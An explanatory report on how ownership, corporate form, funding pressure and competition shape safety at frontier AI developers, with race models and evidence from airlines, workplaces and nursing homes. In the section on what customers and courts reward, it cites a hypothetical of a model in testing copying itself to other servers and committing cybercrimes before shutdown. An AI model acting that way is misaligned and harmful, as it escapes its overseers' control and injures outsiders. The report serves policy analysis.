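# Profit, Corporate Structure and Safety at AI Companies, and the Choice between Open and Closed Models

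## Who owns the AI labs, and what do open and closed mean?

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company or institute that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Nearly all the leading labs are businesses that need very large sums from investors and customers, and many also promise to put safety first. Critics doubt that a company under such financial pressure can keep that promise, and a few companies have responded by adopting unusual corporate structures that limit what investors can make them do. Some labs publish their models for anyone to download, while others keep them on servers they control. That choice affects who can inspect a model, who can misuse it and how its developer earns money.

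### Shareholders, directors and votes

Shareholders own a company. Each share is a claim on part of the company's value and usually carries a vote. Shareholders seldom run the business themselves, but they elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the interest of those they serve.

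A shareholder's voting power need not match their stake in the company. A company can create a class of shares with ten votes each, or attach a special right to a single share, such as the right to name certain directors. Founders of technology companies favour these arrangements because they can sell most of the company and still win shareholder votes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an extreme case. Its seven founders own about 10% of the company, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that one special share nevertheless gives them 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters.

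An organisation's legal form determines whom its directors must serve. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and it can earn a surplus but cannot pay it out to owners. Its directors must pursue its stated purpose, and state attorneys general oversee its charitable assets. Directors of an ordinary company have traditionally had a duty to maximise value for stockholders, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013). Courts give boards wide latitude over how to do this, so an ordinary company can spend heavily on safety if its directors believe this serves the company in the long run. The directors' legal position is much weaker if they knowingly give up shareholders' returns to benefit outsiders.

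A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that loosens this constraint. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm, requires the company to name at least one public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Its directors must balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity," as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 *AI Safety Index*.

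The duty to balance is hard to enforce. A director meets it if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." A board that weighed safety against revenue would normally pass that test whichever it chose. The form therefore does much more to protect directors who want to put the mission first than to make other directors do so.

The intended beneficiaries also cannot sue to enforce the balance. Directors owe them no duty under the public benefit provisions, and only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue. They need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Delaware sets no such minimum for derivative suits (suits that shareholders bring on the company's behalf) in ordinary corporations, according to Open Casebook.

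The required stake is far larger at OpenAI than at Anthropic. OpenAI is not listed on a stock market, so the requirement is 2% of the company, worth about $25 billion at its November 2026 valuation. Anthropic's listing that month cut its requirement to $2 million, or roughly 24,000 shares at the offer price, which a small fund or a group of activists could assemble. Disclosure is also limited. A PBC must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

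A company can also give up the status. Elon Musk's xAI, the developer of the Grok models, registered in Nevada as an ordinary company in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, the next month. In May 2024 it amended its charter to drop the status, without announcing the change. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI continued to describe itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation, most recently in May 2025, in its litigation against OpenAI. Leaving would not have been much harder under Delaware's PBC rules, which require no special majority vote to drop the status.

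### Who controls the main developers

The benefit-corporation label therefore matters less than who elects the board. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. At Anthropic, a trust whose members hold no company stock elects four of the seven directors, as The Tech Portal reported when the company's shares began trading.

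Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, in 2026. SpaceX gives insiders shares with ten votes each and public investors shares with one, according to prospectus excerpts cited in Reuters' *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. Musk has 85% of the vote, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*.

Stakes move with every funding round, so the last column of the table dates each entry.

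| Developer | Legal form | Who owns it and who controls it | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit foundation | The foundation appoints all directors. It held 26% in October 2025, before later share issues; Microsoft holds 24%, and employees and other investors hold most of the rest. | September 2026 for Microsoft's stake |
| Anthropic | PBC, listed on Nasdaq | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the founders cast 50.1% of general shareholder votes. Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth over $100 billion. | November 2026 |
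| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, whose parent Alphabet is an ordinary listed company | Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of its votes. | 2025 |
| Meta | Ordinary listed company | Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes. | 2025 |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary listed company | Elon Musk holds a large majority of the votes. | May 2026 prospectus |
| Microsoft | Ordinary listed company | Each share has one vote, and no shareholder has control. | 2025 |
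| Mistral | Private French company | Its founders and private investors own it. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML is the largest shareholder, with about 11%. | September 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Private Chinese company | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls it; his hedge fund High-Flyer financed it. | 2025, before the outside funding of 2026 |
| Alibaba | Ordinary company, listed in New York and Hong Kong | The public holds most shares, but a partnership of senior managers can nominate a majority of directors. | 2025 |
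| Z.ai | Chinese company, listed in Hong Kong | Founders, venture funds, state-backed funds and public investors own it. | January 2026 |
| Ai2 | US nonprofit | It has no owners; a board governs it. Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen set it up in 2014. | 2025 |

Outside shareholders could outvote the people in charge at few of these companies. Musk and Zuckerberg, for example, don't need a trust or a foundation to resist investors who want faster returns. But among the commercial developers in the table, only OpenAI and Anthropic have a mission guardian, a body that can override investors for the sake of a stated purpose.

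### What the money is for

A company still has to attract investors, whoever controls its votes. Anthropic's initial public offering (its first sale of shares on a stock exchange) in November 2026 was the largest on record. It brought in $81.3 billion, and a private sale to companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent brought in a further $26 billion, according to The Tech Portal. The founders themselves sold more than 23 million of the shares in the public offering, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price.

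Anthropic's contracts and leases commit it to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all on data centres and chips, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), which cites the amended prospectus. About $69.8 billion of that falls due in the year from September 30, 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace, which is slightly less than those payments alone. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

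The headline figure overstates the firm obligation. About $213.8 billion of it depends on conditions, such as financing or regulatory approval, or falls under contracts that can be terminated, which leaves about $680 billion. The payments stretch to 2045, and the agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft oblige Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At least $5.9 billion of that went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude, while at most 27%, or $2.4 billion, went on answering paying customers' requests. Revenue was $16.3 billion, so the models on sale bring in far more than they cost to run. The main expenses are building their successors and reserving capacity years ahead.

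OpenAI is further than Anthropic from covering its costs. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to investor documents described in Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* cautions that the companies' revenues are hard to compare directly because they have historically counted sales in different ways.

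OpenAI must therefore keep returning to investors, who can influence the company without votes because they can refuse to fund it. It had hoped to raise at least $30 billion in the autumn of 2026 but cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as doubts grew about spending on AI infrastructure, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

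Many of the investors are also suppliers, and some are rivals. Microsoft booked $10 billion of revenue from its agreements with OpenAI in the September quarter, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). That equals OpenAI's entire revenue for the same three months. Google owns a large stake in Anthropic, expects at least $121.3 billion from it for computing by 2033, and sells competing models. Investor pressure on these labs can therefore come from a company that gains from their growth in several ways, not all of which are reflected in the size of its stake.

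### From closed to open models

Developers sell or give away access to a model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Releases vary in how much access they give.

- At the most closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. OpenAI announced in July 2025 that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and kept the model itself in-house.
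- A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through the developer's own service or a partner's. Claude is an example. Customers send it requests through an app, a programming interface or a cloud company, and Anthropic keeps the weights. It can monitor use, block a customer or withdraw the model.
- Some developers let people download the weights but attach conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 4, from April 2025, obliges any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.
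- Others publish the weights under a licence with almost no conditions. Z.ai did so with GLM-5 in February 2026, under the MIT licence, a short standard text that allows commercial use and modification.
- An open-source model comes with its weights, its code and enough about its training data for others to study and rebuild it. Ai2's Olmo 3, from November 2025, includes the training data itself and snapshots of the model from successive stages of training.

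Most downloadable models are more accurately called "open-weight" than "open source", the term journalists and developers often use for all of them. "Open-weight" means only that the developer has released the weights. In ordinary software, source code is the human-readable text that programmers use to understand and rebuild a program. Weights are closer to the finished program. A person who downloads GLM-5 can run it, retrain it for a new task or strip out its refusals, but cannot learn from the weights which texts Z.ai trained it on, and could not repeat the training. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, published a definition for AI in 2024 that requires the code and detailed information about the training data as well as the weights. Llama, GLM and DeepSeek's models do not meet that definition.

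The terms "open" and "closed" also fit models better than companies. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025 while keeping its strongest ones closed, so "an open developer" usually means one whose best models are available to download. An open-weight release is hard to undo, because a developer can take down its own copy but cannot recall the copies that other people have already made.

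A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A system card, also called a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its capabilities, tests and risks.

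## Why might profit and competition hold safety too low, and why might they not?

The argument that commercial pressure holds safety too low is based on externalities, which are costs of a company's decisions that fall on people outside the company. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the cost, though they may never have bought anything from the developer. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will spend too little on preventing such harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the incentive to prevent harm is weakest where the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

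Lawsuits can make a company bear some of the cost of the harm it causes, but it can lose no more than it is worth. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility will treat it as a $100 million loss. It may therefore build a plant it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely. Insurance doesn't solve this by itself. Part of the premium would pay for losses the utility would never have had to bear, so it has little reason to buy full cover.

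Customers could reward safety by paying more for it if they could tell which products were safer. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, compare AI to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. Developers don't fully understand their models either, so a company may sincerely overrate the safety of its product.

Testing also takes time, and a rival can use that time to win customers. OpenAI wrote in a 2019 post that many companies would prefer to release only safe systems but believe they can't, because others might beat them to market.

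### A worked example

Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion, which is between OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations in November 2026, has a model ready for release. Another month of testing would cut the chance of a $5 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.8%. That reduction is worth $10 billion to society but at most $3 billion to the company, because the company can lose only $1.5 trillion.

Suppose a month of extra testing is worth $3 billion to a company. If it has no rival, the delay costs it $2 billion in postponed sales, so it waits and does the testing. If a rival is about to release a similar model, the company would also lose $4 billion of business to that rival. The delay would then cost $6 billion, so the company releases without the extra testing.

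Society would prefer the company to wait in both cases. Most of the extra cost of delay isn't a loss to society, because the $4 billion that one company loses is revenue for another.

The externality cuts the value that the company puts on testing from $10 billion to $3 billion, and competition raises the cost of testing from $2 billion to $6 billion. With these numbers, the company releases too early only when both are present. It would wait despite its rival if it bore the full cost of a disaster, and it would wait despite the externality if it had no rival. But the externality can be enough on its own, since a monopolist would release too early if delay cost it $4 billion.

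The decision to wait also depends on how much the company is worth. A start-up worth $10 billion would value the same month of testing at only $20 million. With a rival present, a company would wait only if it were worth more than $3 trillion.

The $3 billion is also a high estimate, because it assumes that a disaster would wipe out the company's whole value and that testing would prevent some disasters. If the rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, the disaster may happen anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which a catastrophe ruins everyone. That outcome is equally bad for the developer that caused it and the one that came second, so only the fear of coming second affects the choice between leading and following.

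The example so far assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. A negligence rule, under which it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, can change the answer. Shavell shows that this rule gives a company with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care. If reasonable care includes the extra month of testing, a company that skips it faces a 1% chance of losing $1.5 trillion, an expected loss of $15 billion, while a company that does the testing owes nothing even if disaster strikes. Testing now saves the company an expected $15 billion, which is enough to make it wait even when it has a rival. This depends on courts being able to judge how much testing was reasonable, which is hard with a technology this new.

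People disagree about how much the limit on liability matters in practice. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it, while start-ups such as Mistral probably could not. Trout thought Anthropic might be an exception, because it was the start-up most likely to be able to raise more money. Anthropic now has more than six times that amount in cash and short-term investments. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could pay for a disaster costing trillions.

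Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI insurance, thinks the fear of commercial failure is a bigger problem. He draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a company's caution depends on what it thinks is most likely to bankrupt it. A company that mainly fears a huge lawsuit may take more care than is efficient, while one that mainly fears running out of money takes even less care than would be expected from the limit on its liability. AI start-ups that lose money and depend on new investment are closer to the second kind.

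### The race model

Competition can also lower safety even when there is no profit to be made and no harm to outsiders. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c − s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

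A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case is one in which teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s × e*, so the expected gain is *εse/μ*. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Each team wins one time in *n*, so that cost is *ε/n*. The gain and the cost balance when

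*s = μ / (en)*

If this is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises, and it increases with *μ* because a team gains less by cutting corners when ability varies widely.

Putting *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1 into the model's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
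| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it cuts precautions, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When enmity between teams is low, however, it can be safer for them to know every team's capability than to know only their own.

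More teams make the race more dangerous when teams know nothing or everything about each other. When each team knows only its own capability, more teams can make the race safer. At *μ* = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

These results rest on strong assumptions. In the model, the race has a single finish line, and only the winner's precautions matter. Safety always slows a team down and never improves the product. No team has customers to lose or a regulator to answer to, and teams cannot make binding agreements. Commercial AI differs in most of these respects, since several companies sell models at once and each replaces its models every few months. Askell and colleagues point out that such a race may never end, and that companies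 may still hurry to stay ahead if the gaps between them are small. They add that coming second can be an advantage, because a follower can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. The model is therefore weaker evidence about how dangerous the present race is than about which conditions increase the danger.

The earlier result about information looks particularly fragile. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two profit-maximising companies that can change speed at any time, where a disaster would permanently end the profits of both. They found that companies can sometimes slow down without government intervention. When the two are level and only slightly past what is safe, both may pause, but they race if they are far past it. According to the summary of this work in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a slowdown is harder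 to sustain when capabilities are hidden, which is close to the opposite of the earlier result. The likely reason is that companies in this model can respond to each other over time, and a company can match its rival's restraint only if it can see it.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that companies can keep racing forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high enough. Racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as quickly as companies can develop AI.

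Experiments offer some evidence that rivals influence each other's caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the payoffs in a two-company game of this kind. An unsafe round earns 2.4 points against a safe opponent and 2.0 against an unsafe one, while a safe round earns 1.0 and 0.6 respectively. Each unsafe choice also raises the player's own risk of losing everything at the end. People playing for points aren't company boards, but the risk in such a game falls on the player who takes it, so the pattern doesn't depend on harm to outsiders.

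### When is it rational to cooperate?

If every company would prefer a slower and safer race, they might agree to one. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked when a company should hold to such an agreement. Let *p* be the probability that its rival cooperates. Cooperating is rational if

*pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d*

Here *a* is the company's payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it breaks the agreement while its rival keeps it, and *d* if neither cooperates. Cooperation therefore becomes more attractive if the company trusts its rival more, gains more from mutual restraint, loses less by holding back alone, or gains less by cheating, or if a race in which everyone cheats would be worse for all of them.

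The invented example fits this form. The two companies are identical, and each payoff is relative to what a company gets if both release at once, so *d* is 0. If both wait, each gains $3 billion in avoided risk and loses $2 billion to delay, so *a* is $1 billion. A company that waits alone gains $3 billion and loses $6 billion, so *b* is −$3 billion. A company that releases while its rival waits takes $4 billion of business, so *c* is $4 billion.

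Both companies would be better off if both waited, but trust alone cannot make them wait. Even a company that is certain its rival will wait earns $4 billion by releasing and only $1 billion by waiting. If a company that released while its rival kept the agreement lost $5 billion, through a fine or cancelled contracts, cheating would leave it with a net loss of $1 billion. Waiting would then be rational if it thought its rival was more than 60% likely to wait too.

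Real companies face the same rivals repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. But real agreements are vaguer, so companies may disagree about what counts as adequate testing or break a promise without meaning to.

Competition law is another obstacle to cooperation on safety. Laws against cartels stop competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a joint delay could look like such an agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an investigation may deter useful cooperation even if the companies would win in court. Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows. Some cooperation happens anyway, such as a 2025 pilot in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's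 models.

### What customers and courts reward

A safer model is often a better product, though the argument so far treats safety mainly as a cost. Businesses want software that follows instructions and doesn't invent facts. Trout gives the example of hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as true. They discourage banks and other cautious customers from using AI for important work, so a developer that eliminated them would gain a large advantage. In such cases, competition pushes companies to spend more on safety. In some economic models, companies selling similar products even spend too much on it to win each other's customers.

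The effect of competition also depends on a company's place in the supply chain. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled one developer providing a language model to several companies that build products on it. Competition generally led those companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The developer could still invest too little, because it did not capture the full value of its safety work. Competition therefore helps companies that sell finished products protect their users, but frontier developers are usually the suppliers.

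Accidents can also hurt profits by driving away customers, bringing lawsuits and inviting stricter regulation, so a company that plans to be in business for decades has reason to avoid them. Its employees and investors may also care about not harming people. Askell and colleagues assume purely profit-seeking companies only as a kind of worst case, and say they don't find the assumption plausible. They argue that drug companies, which gain a great deal from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces have made failures too costly.

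A careful company may also raise standards at other companies. If it publishes test results, customers can ask its rivals for theirs. If it finds a better way to make models behave, others can copy it. Companies have copied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and has made models safer and easier to sell. But copying weakens the incentive to do the research, because the company that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. This problem is worst for exploratory research that may never improve a product.

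These forces work best on frequent, visible harms to paying customers, such as wrong answers or faulty code. They work less well when users can't see the harm or recognise it only slowly. Trout gives the examples of personal data collection and chatbots that gradually reinforce a user's delusions. Customers may not care when the victim is an identifiable outsider, such as a writer whose copyrighted text a model reproduces, but the victim can sue.

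Customers and courts put little pressure on companies to prevent rare disasters that mainly hurt outsiders. Trout gives the example of a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to other servers and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. No one has bought the model yet, so customers can't punish the developer in advance by choosing a safer product. Prevention is also hard to advertise. In most years there will be no disaster whether or not a company has taken precautions, so buyers can't tell if a developer was careful or just lucky.

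Reputation fills only part of this gap. A major accident at one AI company would probably damage the whole industry, as Three Mile Island damaged American nuclear power. Companies therefore share an interest in safety, but each can leave the others to pay for it. As evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks, Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers said that safety research should have higher priority. This is weak evidence about companies, because the researchers could have meant the whole field, including universities and governments.

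### Is it profit or rivalry?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams cut corners on safety because they would rather win than see someone else win. They have no shareholders, and they would act the same way whether the prize were money, military power or a place in history, so by this reasoning nonprofits and governments would race too.

Lab leaders' statements about the stakes give the view some support. Trout argues that these leaders appear to believe that whoever wins the race to human-level AI will decide humanity's future. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. His guess is not evidence, but the leaders' public statements are hard to explain by profit alone.

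Governments face a similar choice, even though they have no investors to satisfy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their own developers if they think other countries won't adopt them too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a state that regards coming second as infinitely bad will give up any safeguard that slows it down.

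Even developers with good intentions could produce a disaster. Suppose ten of them independently judge whether a dangerous system is safe to release, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one releases it is about 40%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it comes from the number of people who can act alone.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They argue that the economic system itself is the problem because it rewards competition, profit and speed at the expense of safety, and they propose treating AI as a common resource. Their argument is mostly a broad critique of economic growth, and it doesn't show that a state-run or nonprofit race would be slower. But profit affects who can compete, because training a frontier model takes billions of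 dollars and a developer that keeps turning down revenue will struggle to raise that much. Even founders who care mainly about power or prestige therefore have to satisfy investors who care about returns.

This distinction affects what a special corporate structure can achieve. In the invented example, suppose a mission guardian made the company count the full $10 billion benefit of testing. The company would then wait, even though delay costs $6 billion. The guardian would have corrected for the externality while the company still had a rival.

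But a guardian that cares about humanity must also consider what the rival will do. Suppose it believes that falling behind a less careful competitor would raise the chance of the same disaster by 0.2 percentage points. That would cancel the benefit of testing, so the guardian would approve the release even without pressure from shareholders. Anthropic has used a version of this reasoning to argue against pausing alone.

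## What has financial pressure done to safety in other industries?

Few companies build frontier AI, and most have sold models for only a few years, so there is too little data to measure how financial pressure affects their safety. Economists have measured this effect in older industries, where accidents happen often enough to study.

It is hard to tell whether financial pressure makes companies less safe. An airline with low profits and many accidents may have bad managers who cause both, or the cost of the accidents may have lowered its profits. The ideal experiment, as *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) describes it, would give extra money to one of two identical companies, chosen at random, and compare their injury rates afterwards. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers look for events that come close to it.

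### Companies short of money

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accidents of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with each airline's operating margin in the previous year. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax. Using the previous year's margin prevents the cost of an accident from distorting the profit figure. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is the difference between 3.42 and 3.17 accidents per million flights.

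Bad management doesn't easily explain this result. The effect became larger when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, which removes lasting differences between well-run and badly run airlines. But if an airline's management got worse over time, that could still have caused both its losses and its additional accidents.

The effect was strongest at small airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the six largest. This may be because large airlines can raise money more easily or because regulators watch them more closely. Accidents were too rare to establish that size made a difference, so Rose also examined incidents, hazardous events short of an accident. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. Large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable, but a careful airline may report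 more of what goes wrong. Earlier studies had found little connection between airlines' finances and accidents, which Rose attributes partly to their small samples.

Cohn and Wardlaw used injury records from 25,380 American workplaces, belonging to 2,251 companies, for 2002 to 2009. Comparing workplaces with themselves over time, they found that injuries were 5.6% higher the year after a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets. Companies choose how much to borrow, however, so this could still be a coincidence. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

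- A 2004 law let American companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, a windfall for those that had such profits.
- Credit markets froze in 2007 and 2008, which hurt companies that happened to have a lot of debt to repay just then.
- Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, so oil companies had more cash to spend on their workplaces in other industries.

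In each case they compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. Injuries fell when cash came in and rose when it ran short. The estimates imply that extra cash flow worth about 15% of a company's assets would reduce injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%.

The individual tests have weaknesses. In the credit-crisis test, injury rates at the two groups of workplaces were already following different trends before the crisis, and the oil test covered only 150 affected workplaces from 19 companies. But the three events affected largely unrelated sets of companies, so one hidden cause is unlikely to explain all three results.

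Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe, which found, however, that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations. They reply that its sample was small, and that a company can cut safety spending in ways that injure workers without breaking a rule. Debt could in principle improve safety by forcing managers to run a tighter operation. But *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety got worse after companies broke the conditions of their loans, which gives lenders more power over them. It attributes the decline to the lenders' pressure to cut costs.

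### Companies chasing a target or a boom

A company with plenty of cash may still neglect safety if its managers are trying to meet a profit target. Analysts forecast listed companies' quarterly profits, and investors can punish even a small miss. eBay's share price fell 22% after the company missed a forecast by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

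In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) examined whether pressure to meet earnings forecasts leads to more worker injuries. They combined company accounts with more than 35,000 yearly injury records from workplaces at 868 companies, covering 2002 to 2011. They compared companies that met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share with the rest, because companies that narrowly reach a forecast are more likely to have strained to do so. The median workplace at these companies had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at the rest, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. After Caskey and Ozel allowed for other differences, the injury rate was 5% to 15% higher at the companies that narrowly reached the forecast.

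This study has no equivalent of the tax windfall, so strong demand could also explain the result. It could make workers busier, which would cause more injuries and lift profits to the forecast without any manager trading safety for profit. The evidence for pressure is that, among companies that just met forecasts, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight, and where each employee produced more. The gap in injuries between companies that just met forecasts and others was smaller in industries with strong unions and in states where injuries raised a company's insurance costs by more. It was also smaller among companies that relied on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record.

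Financial pressure may also harm people outside the company. A 2022 study by Thomas, Yao and colleagues, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found that American companies released 15% more toxins when they were close to their earnings forecasts. Pollution is closer to the problem of externalities than staff injuries are, because employees can demand higher pay for dangerous work or leave.

Profit targets may also complicate Rose's result. A later study of 133 American airlines, covering 1990 to 2007, found that they were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit target, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. If a lack of money alone explained accidents,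 airlines far below their targets should have had the highest accident risk.

High demand can also harm safety. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied American metal mines using changes in world metal prices, which a mine can't control. When prices rose, injuries and violations of safety rules rose substantially. Time spent on safety reduces production, which costs a mine more revenue when metal is expensive. But when a price change gave a mine more cash without making its own output more valuable, injuries fell. This suggests that a shortage of money can harm safety too, though in these mines the effect of booms was usually stronger.

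### New owners

Private-equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied what happened when these firms bought American nursing homes. The data covered 4.2 million short-stay patients and about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017. Private-equity firms bought 1,674 of those homes.

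After the buyouts, deaths during a patient's stay and the following 90 days rose by about 2% relative to other homes. That figure probably understates the harm, because the homes admitted healthier patients after the buyouts. Patients tend to choose a home near where they live, so Gupta and colleagues corrected for this by comparing patients according to whether their nearest home had a private-equity owner. That is largely a matter of luck, and it did not predict how sick a patient was. They estimated that private-equity ownership raised deaths by 11%, or one to two extra deaths per 100 patients.

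Staffing changes are a partial explanation for the extra deaths. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after a buyout. The homes hired more registered nurses, whose work is the most medical, and seem to have maintained care for the sickest patients. The extra deaths were mainly among patients at lower risk.

The method corrects for which patients went to which home, but only partly for which homes the investors chose to buy. Smaller studies had found little or no harm. One, by Huang and Bowblis, covered five chains in Ohio and found little sign of declining quality, though it didn't examine deaths. Gupta and colleagues compared only for-profit homes, so their result concerns a stronger, shorter-term push for profit and can't show whether nonprofit homes are safer.

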